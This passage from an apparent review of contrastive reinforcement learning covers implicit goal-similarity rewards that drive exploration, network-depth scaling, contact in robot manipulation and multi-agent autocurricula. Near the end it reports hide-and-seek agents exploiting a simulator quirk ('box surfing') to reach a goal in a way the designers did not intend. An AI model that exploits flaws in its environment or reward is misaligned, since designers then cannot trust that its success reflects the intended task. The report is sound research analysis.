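Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent's creative-looking behaviour may have emerged because people did not guide it. Their comparisons cannot settle this, since the researchers measured how often each method succeeded but not how. The agent with dense rewards rarely finished an arm task, so there are few completed solutions to classify. The agent with graded goals would make a better comparison, but they do not report how it moved the block. It might have flicked the block in some runs and lifted it in others, as the single-goal agent did.

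A low success rate can also make an agent's strategies look less varied than they are. Suppose a guided agent discovers both methods equally often but masters only lifting before training ends. An observer who looked only at successful episodes might conclude that guidance had ruled out the other method, when more training would have let the agent master it too. A fair test would compare guided and unguided agents that succeed equally often, and would classify their episodes by a rule fixed in advance.

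It would also need many more seeds. If one guided run in five produced a flicking policy, a batch of five runs would contain no flicks about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With twenty runs, the chance falls to about 1%. The answer would probably also depend on the kind of guidance. For example, a set of easier goals might favour lifting if some of them show the block in mid-air, but favour neither method if all of them show it on the floor of a bin.

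## Why the agent explores before it has ever succeeded

Until the agent first reaches the goal, the critic has no data from which to estimate the probability of reaching it. Liu and colleagues saw that the critic's scores still led the arm to its object and eventually to the goal, but they could not explain why. Bastankhah and colleagues presented an explanation at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They argue that before the first success, the score works as a rough record of where the agent has been. An untrained network gives almost every state a representation close to the goal's. Training moves the representations of visited states away from the goal's, and the actor heads for states whose representations are still close to it.

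### Goal similarity as an implicit reward

Goal similarity is the inner product of a state's representation and the goal's, ψ(s)·ψ(g). Bastankhah and colleagues scale all representations to length 1, so goal similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Goal similarity need not match physical distance, so a state on the far side of a wall from the goal can have a goal similarity of 0.9 while a state right beside the goal has 0.1.

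The derivation starts from an alignment assumption. Training pulls φ(s, a) towards the representations of the states that followed action a, so Bastankhah and colleagues assume that it ends up equal to their average:

φ(s, a) = average of ψ(f) over later states f

with the later states drawn by the same geometric rule as in training. Taking the inner product of both sides with ψ(g) turns the critic's score for the goal into an average of goal similarities:

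φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) × [m₀ + γm₁ + γ²m₂ + …]

where mₜ is the expected goal similarity of the state t steps later. Apart from the factor (1 − γ), which is the same for every action, the right-hand side is a discounted total reward. This is their Theorem 1: under the alignment assumption, an actor that maximises the critic's score for the goal also maximises the discounted total of goal similarity. Goal similarity is thus an implicit reward, a quantity that the agent in effect maximises although nobody supplied it as a reward.

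Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent can go one of two ways. One way leads through three unvisited states, each with a goal similarity of 0.9, and the other through three visited states, each with 0.1. Counting only those states, the totals are

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 2.44

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 ≈ 0.27

so the agent favours the unvisited states. The scores are these totals multiplied by (1 − γ), or about 0.24 and 0.03, and with an entropy weight α of 0.1 the agent would go towards the unvisited states about 90% of the time.

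Even when the agent has never reached a goal, the sum of goal similarities is well defined and differs from one action to another, although the critic's score is meaningless as a probability. The official objective, ρ(g), is zero for every policy that never reaches the goal, but the implicit reward is higher for some failures than for others, so it can still guide the actor.

The alignment assumption cannot hold exactly in general. Averaging vectors of length 1 that point in different directions gives a vector shorter than 1. Since φ(s, a) has length 1, it can equal the average of the later states' representations only if those representations are all the same. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that training makes them the same in an idealised case where separate episodes never share a state. They also consider representations spread evenly over all directions. The average then points the same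 way as φ(s, a) but is much shorter, about 1/64 as long for representations of 64 numbers. This constant factor does not change which action scores highest, so the conclusion still holds. Neither case quite describes a robot arm, because its episodes overlap near the start and its representations are never spread perfectly evenly.

The theorem also does not cover actions the agent has never tried in a given state, which are the kind that matter for exploration. Training can align φ(s, a) only with futures that the buffer contains, so the score of an untried action depends on how the network generalises from other experience.

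### Why visited states stop resembling the goal

If the implicit reward never changed, the agent would go to the most goal-like region within reach and stay there. Theorem 2 describes how training prevents this. Suppose that the agent has not yet seen the goal, that ψ(g) stays fixed, and that every other representation starts as the same multiple c of ψ(g) plus independent random noise. With a large batch and a small learning rate, training on the contrastive loss then very probably brings every representation in the data to right angles with ψ(g), so the goal similarity of visited states falls to zero.

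A component shared by all the representations doesn't help the critic tell them apart. If the length of this component, c, is 0.9, it adds 0.81 to the score of every pair, related or not, and a true pair can score at most 1. With one true later state and two negatives, the critic could give the true state a probability of at most 0.38, barely better than the one third it would get by guessing. If the shared component were gone and unrelated states scored 0, the probability could rise to 0.58. Because each vector has a fixed length, a larger shared component leaves less of that length for distinguishing states.

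The proof starts with a single update, in which the loss moves φ(s, a) towards the true later state and away from the negatives with equal total weight. All these states have the same component along ψ(g), so the movements cancel in that direction but not in the others, and the vector grows longer. Scaling it back to length 1 shrinks every component, including the one along ψ(g). For example, if an update stretches the vector to length 1.05, a goal similarity of 0.9 drops to about 0.86. Later updates repeat this until no component along ψ(g) remains.

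The last step depends on the scaling, which Liu and colleagues' program did not include. Without scaling, the same calculation leaves the shared component unchanged. Their penalty on large scores would tend to shrink that component, so the outcome may be similar, but Theorem 2 does not prove this for the version that first moved the block.

A neural network that has not yet learned which states follow which gives nearly the same output for every state, including the goal, so all states start with high similarity to the goal without any special preparation. The actor then moves toward states with high similarity, and the critic lowers their similarity when the goal is not found there. Together, these two effects produce exploration without a separate instruction to explore. This answers Liu and colleagues' other doubt, that nothing in the method appeared to drive exploration.

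The process reverses once the agent finds the goal. The goal now appears in the buffer as a true later state, so training pulls the representations along the successful path towards ψ(g). This forms a trail of high goal similarity from the start to the goal, which the agent follows again. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this in their experiments but do not prove it, and they describe the rise in similarity along the path as slight.

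### A disk puzzle without a neural network

To find out whether the exploration depends on neural networks, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version of the agent without any. It stores a separate vector of 16 numbers for each state and updates the vectors directly with the contrastive loss. It has the rules of the environment, so it can look up the state each action leads to and compare that state with the goal. The vectors all start close to one another, as Theorem 2 requires.

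One experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three positions, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, there are 27 possible arrangements. The researchers measured the correlation between how often the agent visited a state and how similar that state was to the goal. Before the agent found the goal, the correlation turned negative, meaning that the agent tended to visit states more often if they were less like the goal. After it found the goal, the correlation turned positive. The same pattern appeared with four and five disks.

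A correlation cannot show whether similarity guides the visits or the visits change similarity, and according to the theory both happen. The change of sign is still informative, because a method that learned to always seek familiar states, or always avoid them, would not produce it.

The researchers then replaced the vectors with a table of one number for each pair of states, and updated it with the same loss. This agent needed roughly 100 times as many samples to find the goal and ended with a low success rate. This is probably because the table's entries are independent. Before the first success, the goal never appears in a training batch, so no update changes any entry for the goal and the agent has no reason to leave the places it knows. With vectors, an update that separates two other states also changes how similar each of them is to the goal.

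Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that the exploration comes from learning low-rank representations, in which short vectors, rather than independent entries, determine all the similarities. This supports Liu and colleagues' preprint claim, which they later softened, that the separate representations drive exploration. It also avoids the small-batch problem in Liu and colleagues' single-network experiment. However, the disk puzzle is tiny, and an agent that knows the rules has an easier problem than one controlling the arm.

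### Changing what looks like the goal

The strongest evidence for the implicit reward comes from experiments in which the researchers changed the representations or the agent's starting position and watched where it went. For these tests, they returned to neural networks and used Four Rooms, a standard maze of four rooms connected by doorways.

In one experiment, researchers moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal at various stages of training. The agent went to the nearest region of high goal similarity, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. This suggests that it wasn't simply heading for the goal.

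In another experiment, researchers fixed the representations of a small patch of the top-right room to match the goal's. The agent visited that room far more often than an agent without the change. Even in episodes where it reached the real goal, it often detoured through the patch. Only the patch's representation had changed, so that change must have caused the detours.

The detours also show how goal similarity differs from the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, which rewards the agent for entering a state of higher potential and subtracts that reward when it leaves. The agent collects goal similarity at every step it spends in a goal-like state, so it can gain more by lingering or making a detour. This does little lasting harm in ordinary training because visited states lose their similarity to the goal, but the researchers had prevented that loss by holding the patch fixed.

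When Bastankhah and colleagues instead gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's representation, for a goal similarity of −1, the agent avoided the room during and after training and found another way to the goal. This worked for either of two rooms. They suggest that an engineer could use the technique to keep an agent out of dangerous places without writing a reward. They call these results preliminary, and the engineer would still have to know in advance which states are dangerous.

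A further test in the same maze, using the version without neural networks, gave the agent two goals by averaging their representations. The agent reached both goals about equally often and visited both in many episodes. When it had only the farther goal, it took a route that did not pass the nearer one, so it did not visit both simply because one was on the way to the other.

### Goals that nobody can reach

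Theorem 2 concerns regions without the goal, so the cleanest test is an environment with no goal. Bastankhah and colleagues gave the agent an imaginary goal, a random vector matching no state in the Four Rooms maze. Using the version without neural networks, they tracked the state representations as points on a sphere, with the imaginary goal at the top. All the points began near the top and drifted down to the equator, where goal similarity is zero. Points for the starting room drifted first, and points for the last room the agent reached drifted last. Points for states in the same room stayed close together, so the representations lost their resemblance to the goal but kept the layout of the maze.

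The theorem assumes identical starting conditions, which this experiment did not meet because the agent discovered the rooms one after another. The decline occurred anyway, and the researchers think new rooms may even strengthen it. A newly discovered room starts close to the goal vector, so the loss can separate it from an older room by pushing the older one further down.

The researchers tested how much this exploration depends on collecting data for a single goal. They compared the usual agent with one that pursued a new random goal vector in each episode, in a maze where the representations of two small patches started at right angles to the imaginary goal. The single-goal agent avoided the patches, and the places it visited kept becoming less similar to the goal. The random-goal agent entered the patches, so the representations of older rooms had to differ from those of states already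 far from the goal vector. The older rooms' similarity to the goal did not fall to zero, and the agent often got stuck in small areas where that similarity remained slightly higher. In this experiment, the agent's representations and its choice of where to go shaped each other.

The single-goal agent could never find its goal, so it eventually covered the whole maze. By then every state had a goal similarity of zero, and the agent moved at random afterward.

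Liu and colleagues had earlier given an agent an unreachable goal in a maze, hoping this might make agents explore when no real goal is available. Their result was much less encouraging. The agent appeared to head for the goal, got stuck and visited few states.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Liu and colleagues' agent used neural networks, which compute representations of the goal and all other states with the same weights. Reachable states with coordinates similar to the goal's would tend to get similar representations, and ψ(g) could change along with theirs during training. Their goal similarity might then stay high however often the agent visited them. The imaginary goal was a fixed vector unrelated to any place, so no part of the maze could keep resembling it in this way. Theorem 1 predicts that an agent will be trapped if goal similarity doesn't fall where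 the goal is absent. Neither group measured goal similarity in the impossible-goal maze, so this explanation is untested.

### Older ways to explore

Optimism about unknown places is an old idea in reinforcement learning. The agent in *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) keeps a complete model of its environment and starts by assuming that every action in every state gives the largest possible reward. It follows the best policy under that model and corrects the model as it observes what happens, so places it has not examined look attractive. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the agent reaches a nearly optimal average reward in polynomial time, so the time required does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

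In posterior sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, draws one from it, and acts for a while as though that one were real. While the agent is uncertain, successive draws differ and lead it to different places. As it gathers evidence, the draws become more alike and it settles on one policy.

Bastankhah and colleagues compared snapshots of R-MAX and posterior sampling with the single-goal agent in a small maze. The single-goal agent explored like R-MAX, visiting promising states and ruling them out one by one. After it found the goal, it exploited its discovery as quickly as posterior sampling did. High goal similarity has the same role as the maximum reward that R-MAX assumes. But this resemblance is based on observing the agents' behavior, and the proof for R-MAX does not carry over. Bastankhah and colleagues have no guarantee of how many samples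 single-goal training needs, even in a small environment with discrete states.

These methods also differ in how useful their data are for training. When the researchers trained single-goal representations on the experience of a separate R-MAX or posterior-sampling agent, the policy reached the goal only some of the time. It succeeded consistently when the experience came from another single-goal agent with a different random start. An agent can evidently learn this way from another agent's exploration, provided that the other agent is heading for goal-like states.

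In large environments, the more common approach is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Some methods count visits to each state, which works best when there are few distinct states. Others train a network to predict something about each state and reward the agent where the prediction is poor. A known weakness is the "noisy television" problem, where the agent may stay in front of a screen of random static because the static is always unpredictable.

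Bastankhah and colleagues compared the single-goal agent with one that received a reward for reaching the goal plus random network distillation, a widely used prediction-based novelty bonus. They divided the Four Rooms maze into grid cells and counted how many each agent had visited after 300,000 steps. In one variant, a random number changed at every step while the agent was in a particular room. In another, the agent could move freely in an additional dimension that was irrelevant to reaching the goal.

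| Maze | Grid cells | Visited by single-goal agent | Visited by novelty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 121 | 90% | 82% |
| Random signal in one room | 371 | 36% | 91% |
| Irrelevant extra dimension | 1,331 | 40% | 65% |

In the ordinary maze, the single-goal agent succeeded 98% of the time and the novelty agent 90%. The random signal lowered these rates by about 8% and 11%, so it made less difference to success than to exploration. The novelty agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal.

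The single-goal agent still visited at least 400 cells of the larger maze that it did not need to visit. It covered 40% of the maze, or about 530 cells, although the start and the goal both lie on a single layer of 121. The comparison also covers only one novelty method with one weighting of its bonus, and a smaller bonus might have distracted that agent less. Park and colleagues report that, on a harder problem, strong novelty methods never completed a tower of eight cubes in a billion steps.

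Contrastive representations can also be used to design an exploration bonus. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, train the same kind of critic but reward the agent when the critic gives a low score to the state that actually followed. Their agent has no goal and seeks out situations whose consequences it cannot yet predict. A noisy television does not distract it, because static drawn afresh at every step does not help the critic distinguish one future from another. They chose this reward to encourage exploration, whereas the single-goal agent's implicit reward follows from trying to reach a goal. As in the experiments on the arm, Mohamed and colleagues found that performance suffered when a single network replaced the separate representations.

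Agents that only seek reward can also come to explore in another way. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* describes agents that maximise reward without an exploration bonus and still explore, as long as they have a memory and their environment has structure they can exploit. Removing either one eliminated the exploration. Exploration sometimes persisted when the agents could no longer connect an action with much later rewards, which the paper attributes to an effect resembling posterior sampling. This explanation does not rely on goal similarity, so the absence of an exploration bonus does not by itself show which mechanism is at work.

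### Where the explanation stops

Theorem 2 assumes that the goal's representation stays fixed, but in a neural network any update can move it. Bastankhah and colleagues consider the assumption realistic when the visited states are far from the goal and the network is flexible enough to treat the two separately. The assumption becomes less realistic as the agent gets closer to the goal, which is when the agent must learn the last part of a task, such as lining up a peg with its hole.

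In the version without networks, the agent may in the worst case have to visit every state to rule it out, which would be impossible for a robot arm with continuous positions. A network can generalise the loss of similarity from a visited state to its neighbours and so rule out a whole region at once. But it could also wrongly rule out an unvisited doorway because the wall beside it was a dead end. The theorems do not establish how often this happens.

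The mechanism has proved less effective on longer tasks. Park and colleagues found that ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning did about as well as their waypoint method at stacking two cubes, but fell behind as the towers grew. Without waypoints, their own method made little progress on the eight-cube tower. They also tested a simulated walking robot in two mazes, where its only goal was the most distant point. Ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning and one other method were the only two of five rivals to have any success. This fits the idea that contrastive reinforcement learning explores without help, though the waypoint method did better.

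All the interventions took place in mazes. For the robot arm, Bastankhah and colleagues mapped goal similarity at several stages of training on the bin task. The gripper moved towards regions of high similarity, similarity there then fell, and the gripper moved on. This is what the theory predicts, but without an intervention it is weaker evidence than the detours in the maze. The maps also track the gripper, not the block, so they do not show how the agent developed a particular way of moving the block.

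The theory explains why the arm keeps trying new things, but it doesn't predict whether a given seed will end up flicking the block or lifting it. The order in which the agent tries things depends on which states look most like the goal, and that depends on the network's random starting weights and everything the agent has done since. A possible test would be to measure, before the first success in each run, whether a block resting against the wall or a block held in the air has the higher goal similarity. If that measurement predicted the final method across many seeds, the theory would explain the agent's choice of strategy as well as its exploration. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Bastankhah and colleagues report such a test.

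## How network depth and contact with objects change the result

How well contrastive reinforcement learning works depends heavily on network size and the kind of task. Very deep networks produced perhaps the strangest behaviour in this line of research, a humanoid vaulting over a wall. The method works much less well when the agent has to touch and move an object than when it only moves its own body.

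### From 4 layers to 1,024

The depth of a neural network is its number of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers.

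Stacking that many layers normally makes training unstable, because the signal that corrects the weights degrades as it travels back through them. One standard remedy is the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output:

h′ = h + F(h)

where h is the input and F(h) is what the block's layers compute from it. The block only has to learn a change to its input, and the correction signal can bypass it. A second remedy, layer normalisation, rescales the numbers inside each layer so that they neither blow up nor fade away. Wang and colleagues used both, and performance dropped sharply when they removed the normalisation.

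They tested the agents on ten simulated tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal. These are some of the results for 4 and 64 layers:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: push an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Arm: move a cube between bins | 38 | 219 | 5.7 times |
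| Ant: "hardest" maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Ant: long U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 times |
| Humanoid: no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
| Humanoid: U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 times |
| Humanoid: big maze | 0.06 | 59 | about 1,000 times |

The gains were roughly 2 to 6 times on the arm tasks, over 20 times in the ant's two long mazes and at least 50 times with the humanoid. The largest ratios come from baselines near zero, so even after a thousandfold improvement in the big maze, the humanoid spent only 6% of the episode near the goal.

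Extra depth also helped more than extra width. On three tasks, networks with 8 layers of 256 units beat networks with 4 layers of 2,048 units, although the wide networks had far more weights. (The number of weights grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth.)

These agents had no reward or demonstrations, but they trained on more than one goal. The benchmark gives the agent different goals in different episodes, and in the ant's U-shaped maze some of these goals are on the way to the farthest ones. The easier goals may have helped, as they do in a curriculum.

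The deep agents beat every rival method on eight of the ten tasks. In the other two, both humanoid mazes, soft actor-critic learned faster at first and the deep contrastive agent caught up later. Soft actor-critic used networks of ordinary size and a reward for being near the goal. In the U-shaped maze, it trained in 3 hours, compared with 47 for the 64-layer agent. An agent could therefore make progress in that maze without very deep networks.

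### Falling, walking and vaulting

Wang and colleagues compared the humanoid's movement at several network depths. With 4 layers it fell over or threw itself at the goal, while with 16 it walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, where a wall separates the start from the goal, the humanoid with 64 layers struggled to get round the wall and collapsed. With 256 layers, it learned to fold forward and lever itself over the wall, and also to sit on top and wriggle across.

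The descriptions for the first two depths are about reaching a target and those for the last two are about getting past a wall, so the four depths do not form a single progression. Like the descriptions of the flick and the lift, these come from watching episodes, without a count of how many runs or attempts ended in a vault.

Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* describes the humanoid as catapulting itself over the wall, instead of walking around it, to reach the goal faster. The objective favours speed, which explains why an agent would keep vaulting once it could, but not how it discovered the vault.

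Performance in this maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, but training time rose from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024. In the deepest version, only the critic's two networks had 1,024 layers. The actor stayed at 512 because its training had become unstable.

### Whether ability really jumps

Wang and colleagues report that performance often jumps at a "critical depth" instead of rising smoothly. The jump came at 8 layers in one of the ant mazes and at 64 layers in the humanoid's U-shaped maze. They compare this with language models, which seem to gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger.

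Researchers disagree about how to interpret those jumps too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the choice of measure may create them, because all-or-nothing scores rise suddenly while smoother measures of the same models improve steadily. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis in which the jumps still appeared under smoother measures.

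A score such as time near the goal can rise sharply even when the humanoid's skill improves steadily. Suppose the humanoid must get ten movements right in a row to reach the goal. If it gets each one right half the time, it arrives in about one attempt in 1,000. At 80% per movement it arrives in 11% of attempts, and at 90% in 35%. An observer who saw only the arrivals would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

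The score also combines reaching the goal with staying there. An agent that arrives at step 200 and falls out of range ten steps later scores 10, but it would score 800 on the same route if it learned to keep its balance. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) found that deep contrastive agents often reach the goal but fail to remain there safely. Its method adds a one-bit signal that indicates failure. With this guidance, 8-layer networks matched or beat the 64-layer contrastive agents on every task in the paper's depth comparison.

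Random variation between runs is another possible cause. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) traced sudden breakthroughs in language models to gradual changes in how often different seeds succeed. If 20% of runs learned to walk at one depth and 60% at the next, a researcher who trained one agent at each depth could easily see a failure followed by a success. Wang and colleagues also doubled the depth at each step up to 64, so a jump seen at 64 layers could have happened anywhere between 33 and 64, or been a steep rise across that range.

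The choice of score cannot account for everything, since walking and falling are different ways of moving under any score. The evidence for a sharp threshold is much weaker. In the U-shaped maze, the score rose sharply at 64 layers, but Wang and colleagues describe an agent at that depth that still collapsed at the wall. A better test would record how far each agent got through the maze and the share of seeds at each depth whose agents vaulted.

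### What the extra layers do

Deeper networks might help because they explore better, or because they learn more from the same experience. To test these explanations separately, Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once. One, the collector, acted in the environment and stored its experience in a shared buffer. The other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that buffer.

When a deep network collected the data, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments, so depth helped even when both learned from the same data. When a shallow network collected the data, both learners did badly, because even the deep one could not make up for experience the collector had never gathered.

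Maps of the critic's scores suggest that the deeper networks learned to account for walls. In one ant maze, the agent must first move away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to places a short straight-line distance from the goal, even if the wall was in between, while the 64-layer critic gave high scores along the open path. An actor that moves towards higher scores would therefore hit the wall with the 4-layer critic but get around it with the 64-layer critic.

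Depth helped much less when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded data. In two of three such environments, performance fell drastically when depth increased from 4 to 64 layers. Wang and colleagues do not establish why, but the result suggests that the benefit of depth depends on new experience collected by an agent as it improves.

Later work reached similar scores with far fewer layers. *ANCRe* (2026) rearranged the connections between layers, and a 16-layer network then matched or surpassed an ordinary 64-layer one. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), the critic evaluates three actions together instead of one, and 2 layers did about as well as 16 in the ant's hardest maze. So a "critical depth" depends on the network's design and is not a fixed amount of computation that the task requires.

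The training objective also seems to matter. Soft actor-critic and similar methods gained nothing from more than four layers. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) got competitive results from deep networks using a different method that, like the contrastive critic, learns by classification. Learning by classification may therefore make extra depth usable.

### Why contact is difficult

When a humanoid moves its legs, it directly changes the position that it is trying to control. A robot arm affects a block only while touching it. Shen and colleagues argue that this difference is a major reason why contrastive reinforcement learning struggles with manipulation. They write the object's next state y′ in two ways:

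y′ = f₀(y) without contact

y′ = f₁(u, y, a) during contact

Here y is the object's current state, u is the robot's state and a is its action. Without contact, the action does not appear in the formula. At the moment of contact, the formula changes abruptly, and a critic that has learned smooth patterns tends to blur the change.

Training examples often miss the moment when the gripper touches the block. If the contact is 50 steps away and γ is 0.99, only about 3% of the future states sampled for the critic fall within two steps of it. Earlier states show no effect of the contact, and later states mix its effect with everything that happened to the block afterwards.

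Errors can also grow after contact. Shen and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with one contact, that the critic's error is limited by its error about the contact and by how much the object's later motion magnifies that error. For example, a small error about the angle at which a puck leaves the paddle may become a large error about where the puck ends up, and the robot cannot correct the puck's path after the puck leaves.

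On that reasoning, a flick should be harder to learn than a lift. Shen and colleagues expect tasks that need repeated contact, such as picking up and placing an object, to be even harder, because the critic can make errors at more points.

### Sampling around the moment of contact

Their remedy, interaction-weighted resampling, leaves the critic's loss unchanged and alters which later states it trains on. Each candidate state gets the weight

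w = ε + exp(−|d − c| / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the robot's hand (or paddle) and the object, and c is a rough contact distance that a person chooses. The small constant ε keeps every state in play, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls away from c. States near contact therefore appear more often as correct examples.

The published settings for the *Meta-World* tasks are c = 0.09 and 2σ² = 20. If distances are in metres, the printed formula gives a state half a metre from the contact distance about 98% of the maximum weight. Either the program uses a different scale from the printed formula or the preference for contact is very slight.

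Shen and colleagues compared their method with ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning and with a variant that samples later states without regard to contact. They report an average improvement of 19.8% in simulation over the better of the two. That figure matches the average for the ten tasks that improved. The average for all eleven tasks, including the one on which success fell from 75% to 73%, is 17.8%.

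A few tasks account for most of the gain. Success at picking up and placing an object rose from 30.5% to 57%, but the relative change was under 5% on seven of the eleven tasks. Contact matters most when an agent can solve a task in only a few ways. The method helped little or not at all with pushing an object and sweeping it into a hole, which an agent can do in several ways, such as pushing the object or stabbing at it.

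The researchers trained each policy entirely in simulation, then tested it on a real robot arm that plays air hockey on a tilted table. The arm has to hit a falling puck into a small target area. Out of the same 20 targets, ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning hit 5 (25%), the new method hit 12 (60%), and the agents that learned from a sparse reward hit none. The new method's policy struck the puck more reliably and with more upward force.

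With only twenty attempts, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time even if the two contrastive policies were equally good. In simulator conditions meant to match the real table, their success rates were nearly the same (47.7% and 50%). Shen and colleagues suggest that the way a policy makes contact matters more on a real table than in a simulator.

The method also brings back some human knowledge. A person must specify which parts of the state describe the robot, which describe the object, and roughly how close the two must be to touch. The distance need not be exact. On six tasks, the method still had higher average success than the rival methods when the distance was halved or increased by half. For the real robot, people also supplied recorded movements that put the puck back into play. This is much less help than a demonstration of the shot, but it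 builds in the assumption that contact is important, which the agent would otherwise have to discover.

### The same critic in another algorithm

The methods so far reuse old episodes from a replay buffer. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether contrastive learning works without this buffer. It combines contrastive learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns from recent episodes and limits how far each update can change the policy.

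PPO needs to know whether an action was better or worse than the policy's usual choice. Osman and colleagues calculate this advantage from the critic alone:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g)

Q is the critic's score for the action, and V is the average score over the actions the policy might choose. If two equally likely actions score −2 and −4, V is −3 and the advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes the first action more likely and the second less likely, even without any reward.

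Contrastive PPO significantly outperformed earlier contrastive methods on 14 of 18 tasks, which included grid puzzles, team combat and navigation. It matched or exceeded ordinary PPO with hand-designed rewards on 12. In single-agent continuous control, which includes the ant, its normalised score was 0.81, below the older contrastive method's 0.92. None of the tasks involved a robot moving an object, so the results provide no evidence about the problem of contact with objects.

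The count makes the comparison with hand-designed rewards look clearer than it is. In the grid puzzles, the designed reward was 1 for success with tiny penalties for time and collisions, so it was close to sparse. The goals often included a measure of progress. In one puzzle, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a square. The agent's goal was the top value of a hand-built progress score based on the distance between key and door and the distance between agent and target. The agent had no reward function, but the researchers had put much of the knowledge used to design a reward into the goal.

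Osman and colleagues also varied the goals and rewards on two tasks and found that a poor choice of reward hurt performance far more than a poor choice of goal. This is a practical advantage for contrastive learning, which uses a goal instead of a reward. The study shows that reward-free learning also works with another algorithm, but it does not show whether unexpected strategies appear there too, because the researchers measured only success rates.

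### Jumping the wall without a goal

Mohamed and colleagues provide better evidence about unexpected behaviour, because their agent also got over the wall in the humanoid's U-shaped maze. The agent had no goal and was rewarded only for going where its critic predicted the future poorly. It learned to escape the maze by jumping, a strategy that none of the other exploration methods in their main comparison discovered.

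With an ideal critic, the reward is highest for actions that could lead to many different states, provided that those states are already common in the agent's records. In a small branching maze, for example, the agent preferred to wait at a junction from which it could reach several places. An agent trained with a rival method, which rewards distance from past states, went to the deepest point instead. The preference for positions that lead to many states might make the far side of a wall attractive, but the researchers did not test whether this explains the jump.

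After 500 million steps, the agent had visited about 230 distinct positions in the humanoid maze, compared with 31 for a method that explores by learning a model of the environment. The count included height, so leaving the ground could add new positions. In one version of the experiment, the critic predicted only the position of the humanoid's torso, including its height, which may have encouraged jumping.

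All of the agent's networks had two hidden layers, so getting over the wall does not require 256. It does not require a goal on the other side either. The two agents had different objectives and very different networks, but they shared a contrastive critic, a similar body and a wall low enough to clear. Researchers could test how much the wall itself contributed by raising it in steps and recording the height at which each agent starts to walk around it.

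## Strategies that arise among several agents

The wall in the humanoid's maze never changes, so an agent that can clear it has nothing more to learn from it. If another agent builds the wall, that agent can learn to build a better one when the jumper improves, and the jumper then has to improve again. Nobody has to design the next exercise. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, a curriculum that learning agents create for one another as they improve.

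Self-play, long used in Go and chess programs, is the simplest way to get an evenly matched opponent, because a copy of the agent is always about as good as the agent. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) measured the benefit in a card game. With one learning algorithm, an agent that trained against its current self later won 32.5% of its games against a fixed opponent called Smart. An agent that trained only against Smart won 29.9%, and one that trained against older versions of itself won 28.8%. The differences are small, but surprisingly, the agent that trained only against Smart did not do best against it.

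### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. The OpenAI researchers put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with rooms, walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each episode lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At every later step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

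The agents first learned to chase and run away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, making shelters that the seekers could not enter. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase, lock them there and build the shelter far away. They may have learned this so quickly because they already knew how to move and lock boxes.

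Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets an agent move itself without touching the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes as well as the ramps before building. Small teams often ran out of time to do so. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

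The evidence that these strategies were unexpected is better than for the flicked block, because the researchers had predicted hiding, chasing and fort-building but not surfing, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI wrote that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The researchers also recorded how far the agents moved each kind of object and how many they locked, so most of the stages are supported by measurements as well as by watching episodes.

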